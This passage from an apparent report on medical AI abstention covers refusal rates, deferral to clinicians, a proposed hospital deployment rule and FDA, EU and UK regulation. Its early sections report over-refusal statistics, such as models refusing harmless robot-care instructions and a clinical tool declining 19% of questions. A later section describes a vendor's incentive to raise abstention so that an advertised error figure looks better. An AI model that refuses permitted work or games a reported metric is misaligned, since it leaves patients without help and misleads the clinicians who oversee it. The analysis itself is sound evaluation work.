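Outright refusals of ordinary medical questions seem to be rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended questions in nine languages. GPT-4o declined to answer 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 declined 0.06%, o4-mini 0.03%, and Gemini 3 Flash none. But GPT-4o's average again hides who goes without an answer, since it declined no questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. These numbers are small, though, and may reflect the provider's policies as well as the model's behaviour.

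*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers to medical questions, even though some of the questions were potentially hazardous. Another language model checked the answers for refusals, and the researchers reviewed 100 of its judgements by hand.

Refusal rates can be much higher in other settings. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models that refused more harmless instructions were not noticeably less likely to carry out harmful ones (a rank correlation of −0.10). These refusals concern whether an action is safe rather than doubt about a diagnosis, and they are a poor guide to how a chatbot would answer a parent.

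According to Lesaca's account of a *Nature Medicine* study, UpToDate Expert AI, a specialised clinical tool, declined to answer 19% of real clinical questions, far more than general-purpose models did. Nobody can tell whether that was sensible caution or over-abstention without knowing how many of the withheld answers would have been right.

None of these figures measures unnecessary referral. *HealMed* counted a reply as a refusal only if it gave no substantive information, so a chatbot could refer every patient to a doctor and still have a refusal rate of zero. The Stanford study described earlier comes closer, but its 3.5% rate of unneeded clarification and escalation combines questions with referrals, which are a far greater burden on the patient.

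A model can also be over-cautious by giving a wrong label. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) studies models that check treatment recommendations for cancer patients. A model might label a recommendation "unsupported" when the evidence partly supports it and an expert should review it. The paper calls this "clinical over-refusal", but uses the same term when a model wrongly labels such a recommendation "supported". A hospital should count the two errors separately, because the first may deny a patient a useful treatment and the second may expose the patient to a bad one.

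### Whose error it becomes

When a clinician takes over the scans on which the system abstains, abstention changes both the number of mistakes and who makes them. The table uses the clinician's error rates from the earlier example for both groups.

| Who reads the withheld scans | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total | Made by the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
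| A clinician who misreads 10% | 27 | 13 | 40 | 20 |
| A clinician who misreads 30% | 57 | 23 | 80 | 60 |

Both groups benefit with the better clinician. With the worse one, the total number of errors stays the same, but group A has three fewer than before and group B has three more. The clinician now makes 60 of the 80 errors, while the vendor can advertise a selective risk of 2.5%. A vendor whose reputation depends on that figure has a reason to make its system abstain more, even if patients gain nothing.

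*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses abstention under British discrimination law. Applying the same confidence threshold to everyone could still amount to indirect discrimination if it sends a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, into a slower or less consistent process more often than others. The organisation using the threshold would have to show that it is a proportionate way to reduce errors. It would also have to consider less discriminatory alternatives, including recalibration, separate thresholds for different groups, or showing every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones.

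Sargeant and colleagues think the flag is legally safer than abstention because everyone goes through the same process. Their examples are decisions about loans and reoffending, where a human can't predict the outcome any better than the model can. A doctor can examine the patient or order another test, so being diverted to a doctor may be an advantage. A hospital in the second row of the table could argue in its defence that group B's errors fell from 20 to 13. A hospital in the third row would have a much weaker defence. The legally safer design also isn't necessarily better for patients, since the volunteers who looked for animals in the Serengeti photographs did worse when they saw the system's uncertain predictions.

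This analysis places the burden of justifying the threshold on the organisation that uses it. It concerns discrimination rather than medical negligence, so it does not settle who is liable when a doctor misreads a deferred scan. *State v Loomis*, an American criminal case that Sargeant and colleagues discuss, suggests how responsibility might shift. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores at sentencing if they exercised independent judgement and received five written warnings about the scores. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and tend to anchor on the score. A radiologist who receives a flagged scan without extra time or further tests would be in a similar position, formally responsible for the decision but with little more to base it on than the system had.

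## What a deployment rule based on behaviour would contain

A hospital can guard against these problems by agreeing on a deployment rule before it buys a system. A rule based on behaviour would state what the hospital measures, which results it accepts and what it does if the system falls short. Evidence from tests, screening programmes and experiments suggests eleven criteria.

| Criterion | What the hospital measures | Failure it guards against |
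|---|---|---|
| Limit on selective risk | Upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers, from the hospital's own cases | An error rate that held only where the vendor tested the system |
| Minimum coverage | Share of cases the system answers | A system that avoids errors by answering almost nothing |
| Useful withholding | Error rate among withheld answers, compared with accepted ones | Withholding at random |
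| Limits for named groups | The three measures above, in each group | A good average that hides a badly served group |
| Stability | Changes in answers and abstentions when testers reword a question or remove key information | A pass that depends on one lucky wording, or answers given without the evidence |
| Reason and next step | Share of withheld cases where the stated reason was correct and the suggested step helped | Routine disclaimers |
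| Recipient with time to act | Share of deferred cases that a named service reads before a deadline | Patients waiting for a reading that nobody does |
| Joint error | Errors by clinician and system together, compared with current care | Errors that move from the system to the clinician |
| Audits of accepted answers | Errors in a random sample of accepted answers | Automation bias and gradual decline |
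| Renewed testing | The same measures after each update | A new version sold on the old version's results |
| Condition for withdrawal | The result at which a named person switches the system off | A failing system that nobody has the authority to stop |

### Putting numbers on the criteria

The coverage floor should come from the clinicians' workload. If they have time to read 300 of every 1,000 scans, the system has to answer at least 70%.

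Even with a limit on selective risk, a hospital needs to compare withheld with accepted answers, because a system can meet the limit while withholding answers at random. Suppose a system misreads 3% of all scans and withholds its answers on a random quarter of them. Its selective risk would be 3% and its coverage 75%, so it could meet a 5% limit on risk and a 70% floor on coverage. Clinicians would still have to read 250 of every 1,000 scans, even though those scans were no riskier than the rest.

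Besides rewording the questions it puts to a chatbot, the hospital could test stability by removing the child's weight from the ibuprofen question, or the image from a question about a scan. If a system abstained on all of 59 different questions whose images were missing, the hospital could be 95% confident that the system would answer fewer than 5% of such questions.

Reviewers can check the system's stated reasons and suggested next steps in a sample of cases where it withheld an answer. If the system reports that a scan is blurred and suggests repeating it, they would check whether the scan is blurred and whether the second one led to a diagnosis. The deadline for the recipient to act on a case depends on the condition. Two days may be soon enough for a screening mammogram, but a suspected stroke needs attention within minutes.

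The comparison with current care is simple when one clinician now reads every scan. That clinician would read the withheld scans with or without the system, so any difference comes from the accepted ones:

$$\text{change in error rate}=\text{coverage}\times(\text{selective risk}-\text{clinician's error rate on accepted cases}) .$$

In the earlier example, the system added 12 errors per 1,000 scans, so it would fail this criterion. It would pass if the clinician misread at least 2.5% of the accepted scans. The formula assumes that clinicians read hard scans equally well whether or not easy ones are mixed in, which is still uncertain. It also ignores delay, so where patients wait months for a radiologist, the hospital should count the harm from waiting as part of current care.

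For the audits, suppose an independent radiologist reads 100 accepted scans a month without seeing the system's answers, and the hospital investigates if six or more of those answers were wrong. With a true selective risk of 2.5%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the risk rose to 8%, the audit would detect it in 82% of months. Any estimate of how much time the system saves should subtract the time spent on these readings.

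Before anyone depends on the system, the hospital should decide what would lead it to withdraw the system. For example, it might suspend the system after two bad audits in a row. Suspension is realistic only if the clinicians could go back to reading all 1,000 scans at short notice.

### Applying the rule to the 1,000 scans

Suppose the hospital requires coverage of at least 70% and 95% confidence that selective risk is below 5%, and that it fixed the system's threshold before the test. The last column shows what would happen if clinicians read every scan from group B, whose patients were rare in the training data.

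| | Everyone | Group A | Group B | Everyone, if clinicians read all of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 83% | 50% | 75% |
| Selective risk | 2.5% | 1.6% | 16% | 1.6% |
| Upper bound on selective risk | 3.6% | 2.6% | 27% | 2.6% |
| Error rate among withheld answers | 30% | 32% | 24% | 27% |

The system passes overall and in group A, but fails in group B on both coverage and selective risk. The small number of group B scans doesn't explain the failure. A system with a true error rate of 5% would make eight or more errors in 50 answers only about 3 times in 1,000, so the rate in group B is almost certainly above the limit. The withheld answers in group B were wrong more often than the accepted ones, but with 50 of each, chance could explain the difference.

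If clinicians read all of group B's scans, the hospital's overall figures meet both limits, so the arrangement satisfies a rule that applies the coverage floor only to the hospital as a whole. If the rule applies the floor to each group, group B's coverage of 0% fails, and the hospital has to reject the system for everyone or persuade the vendor to improve it.

Under this arrangement, group B gets no benefit from the system but may avoid some harm. If a clinician misreads 10% of the group's 100 scans, the group would have 10 errors without the system and 13 if the system answered half of the scans. If the clinician misreads 30%, it would have 30 errors without the system and 23 with it. So the hospital needs the joint error rate for group B to know whether excluding these patients protects them. They may also wait longer for their results, since a clinician would have to read all 100 scans.

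Under this rule, therefore, the system shouldn't answer for group B as it stands. The rule can't determine whether faster results for 900 patients justify leaving out the other 100, or whether 5% is the right limit, which depends on how much harm an error does. A hospital could buy the system for group A on the condition that the vendor collects more scans from group B and submits the system for another test, but that decision involves fairness and money as well as accuracy.

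### What American regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the system in the 1,000-scan example is a device. Software that advises patients or caregivers is also a device, although the agency doesn't enforce its requirements for some products it considers low-risk.

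Software that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor, based on the patient's symptoms and past treatment, can fall outside the FDA's oversight of medical devices if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for the suggestion. To make that review possible, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers describe in plain language their general method, the data they relied on and the results of their validation studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing, corrupted or unexpected patient data. The agency does not think that software for urgent decisions can meet the condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for the review and automation bias is stronger under time pressure. An FDA staff presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives an alarm for stroke or sepsis as an example of software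 that remains a device.

The FDA therefore wants both evidence of behaviour and some description of internals, but the description can be brief. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), notes that the agency focuses on whether the clinician can understand the basis of a recommendation, whatever technique produced it. Defenders of a behavioural standard would object that this condition sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer could clearly report mediocre validation results and still meet it. Reviewing the reasoning is also not a reliable safeguard, because better rationales made readers in the radiology experiment described earlier more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

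The 2026 guidance also relaxes the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation. The agency won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Whether they are improbable is partly a question of calibration, but the guidance sets no numerical threshold.

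For software that does count as a device, the most relevant document is still a draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is labelled "Not for implementation". According to an FDA bulletin, it will recommend what manufacturers should submit before marketing such a device and how they should maintain it afterwards. A summary, *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, lists a description of the model and its development alongside risk assessment, data management, validation and labelling. In this draft, too, FDA asks for both kinds of evidence. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for the coming 12 months.

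The FDA issued final guidance on planned updates in August 2025, according to the National Law Review. A manufacturer can submit a change control plan that describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. As Kelly explains, the plan should specify performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance, and the manufacturer should not release a change that doesn't meet those criteria. This closely matches the criterion on renewed testing. But the manufacturer's tests don't show how the new version performs at a particular hospital, so the hospital would still need to run its own tests.

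Language models are harder to fit into this system. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Examiners judge trainee doctors by their answers and supervised work, so such an assessment would be largely behavioural. The discussion paper is not even draft guidance, and comments are open until 19 October 2026.

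Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes several questions in the FDA's paper that bear on abstention. The agency is considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations, and whether telling a patient to talk to a doctor makes an answer any less directive. It also recognises that a device can change when its developer alters the prompts or guardrails, even if the underlying model stays the same. Another idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. If the FDA did this, patients would depend heavily on audits and on someone's willingness to withdraw a failing system.

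### What Europe and Britain ask for

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the FDA's guidance. Several of its articles apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices:

- Article 13 requires instructions that help users interpret the output and use the system properly. They have to include its level of accuracy.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.
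- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

Kelly maps the three promises described earlier onto the Act and also points to its requirements for risk management (Article 9), representative data (Article 10) and monitoring after sale (Article 72). Developers must also supply technical documentation, so the Act requires both evidence of behaviour (test results) and a description of internals (the system's general logic and main design choices).

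Article 14 concerns whether people can intervene, but it doesn't set a test of whether they catch the system's errors, which is where the proposed rule is strictest. A hospital could give a radiologist an override button and the authority to use it, and still find that the radiologist and the system together make more mistakes than the radiologist did alone.

These duties do not yet apply. According to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review, an amending law moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

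In 2021, Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing ten non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform as a team, not only on the model in isolation. The principles also include testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after deployment. They mostly concern behaviour, but also cover how developers design a model and choose its data. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI in October 2026.

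| Text | Status in October 2026 | Evidence of behaviour | Description of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Final, not binding | Validation results | General method and data, in plain language |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Validation | The model and how developers built it |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, not binding | Tests and acceptance criteria for each change | What each change modifies |
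| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and monitoring | General logic and design choices |
| British, American and Canadian principles | Not binding | Performance of the human and AI together, and in use | Model design suited to the data and intended use |

None of these texts sets a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. This is understandable, because the right numbers differ between a screening programme and an emergency department. A system can therefore satisfy a regulator without meeting any of the limits in the proposed rule, and a hospital has to set those limits itself.

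### Reporting a model and qualifying a workflow

TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Researchers who follow it report measures of discrimination and calibration, performance estimates with confidence intervals, and results for important patient groups. They also describe how they built the model, how they chose any thresholds, and how others can obtain the model for testing. Such a report would give a hospital much of what it needs to compare systems. But the checklist sets no minimum level of performance, so a complete and honest report could describe a model that nobody should use.

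READY, which Chatrath and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI proposed in September 2026, does have a pass mark. It applies to a whole workflow, including the people who review withheld cases, and not to the model alone. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The organisation chooses a target, such as 76% of cases handled correctly by the system and its reviewers together.
2. It runs the system on one set of cases and picks the cheapest threshold that beats the target by a safety margin.
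3. It fixes that threshold and applies it to a second set of cases.
4. The workflow qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half the cases to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. GLM-5.2 seemed the most efficient because it needed human review of only 10.9% of cases. Its estimated success rate was 76.2%, but the lower bound on that estimate was 72.5%, so it did not qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence. It qualified only by sending every case to a reviewer, which leaves no role for its answers.

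Across the range of targets in the study, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the safety margin of five percentage points, and only 46% qualified without it. A hospital that chooses a threshold that only just meets its limit on past cases should therefore expect to miss the limit about half the time on a stricter test.

The main weakness is that nobody reviewed the withheld cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no workflow could do better than 90%. Every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases to reach an 85% target. The 76% target would also be far too low for most diagnoses, and the task was auditing past records, so the results are weak evidence about patient care.

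Chatrath and colleagues partly address this weakness by calculating how accurate the reviewers need to be. Claude Sonnet 5's workflow would still meet the 76% target if reviewers were right on 68% of withheld cases, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna's would need them to be right on 89%. A vendor could give hospitals a similar figure. Suppose the hospital in the 1,000-scan example wants a joint error rate of at most 5%, or 50 errors. The system makes 20 errors on the scans it answers, which leaves 30 for the 200 it withholds. The vendor could tell the hospital that its clinicians can misread at most 15% of the withheld scans, although a cautious limit would be lower because the 20 errors come from a single sample. The hospital could then test its own clinicians against that limit without repeating the whole study.

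READY also sets out what a hospital must redo when something changes. If the hospital changes only its target or its estimate of the reviewers' accuracy, it can redo the calculation with the saved results. If it changes how it scores answers, it may be able to rescore the existing answers. If the model, its tools or the mix of patients changes materially, it has to run the system again. Changing the threshold or the referral policy after someone has seen the test results also requires new cases. A hospital that decided to send group B to clinicians because of the figures in the table would therefore need another sample before claiming a certified result for that arrangement.

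READY's target is an average over all cases, so a workflow could qualify while failing group B. A hospital would have to add separate limits for each group, along with the criteria for rewording, waiting times and reasons.

### Where internal evidence still helps

Under a rule based on behaviour, a hospital can still use evidence about how a system works, such as the heat map that reveals a network's reliance on chest drains, to choose its tests. Similarly, if the developer's records show few patients like those in group B, the hospital should collect extra scans from that group before testing.

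Inspecting the training data and the network can also help explain a failure. The tests show that the system misreads 16% of group B's accepted scans, but not why. The cause might be too little training data, a scanner that produces noisier images, or a shortcut that works only in group A, and each would need a different remedy. A new test can then show whether the chosen remedy worked.

After an update, a record of the software's components can reveal a change that a behavioural test misses. As calculated earlier, two versions that give the same output on 1,000 scans could still differ on about 3 in every 1,000. Chatrath and colleagues want each result to carry identifiers for the exact code, model and settings that produced it. If those identifiers change, the hospital knows it needs to test again, though not whether the new version is better or worse. A hospital that uses a model over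 the internet would depend on the vendor to report such changes.

In all these cases, internal evidence leads to more testing. The rule could explicitly allow such evidence to justify adding a test or delaying deployment, but never to replace a test. Tang and Chen similarly state that the better calibration of their redesigned medical model is not evidence of clinical readiness.

For very rare conditions, a hospital may have to act directly on information about how developers built a system, rather than use it only to choose what to test. About one person in 10,000 has mirrored organs, so a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year would see roughly ten such patients. Even if the system answered every one of those scans correctly, the hospital would need about six years to reach the 59 correct answers that a 5% limit requires. If the developer's records show that the training data included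 no such patients, the hospital has good reason to send such patients' scans straight to a radiologist. That would add only about ten readings a year, whereas waiting for behavioural proof would expose those patients to errors.
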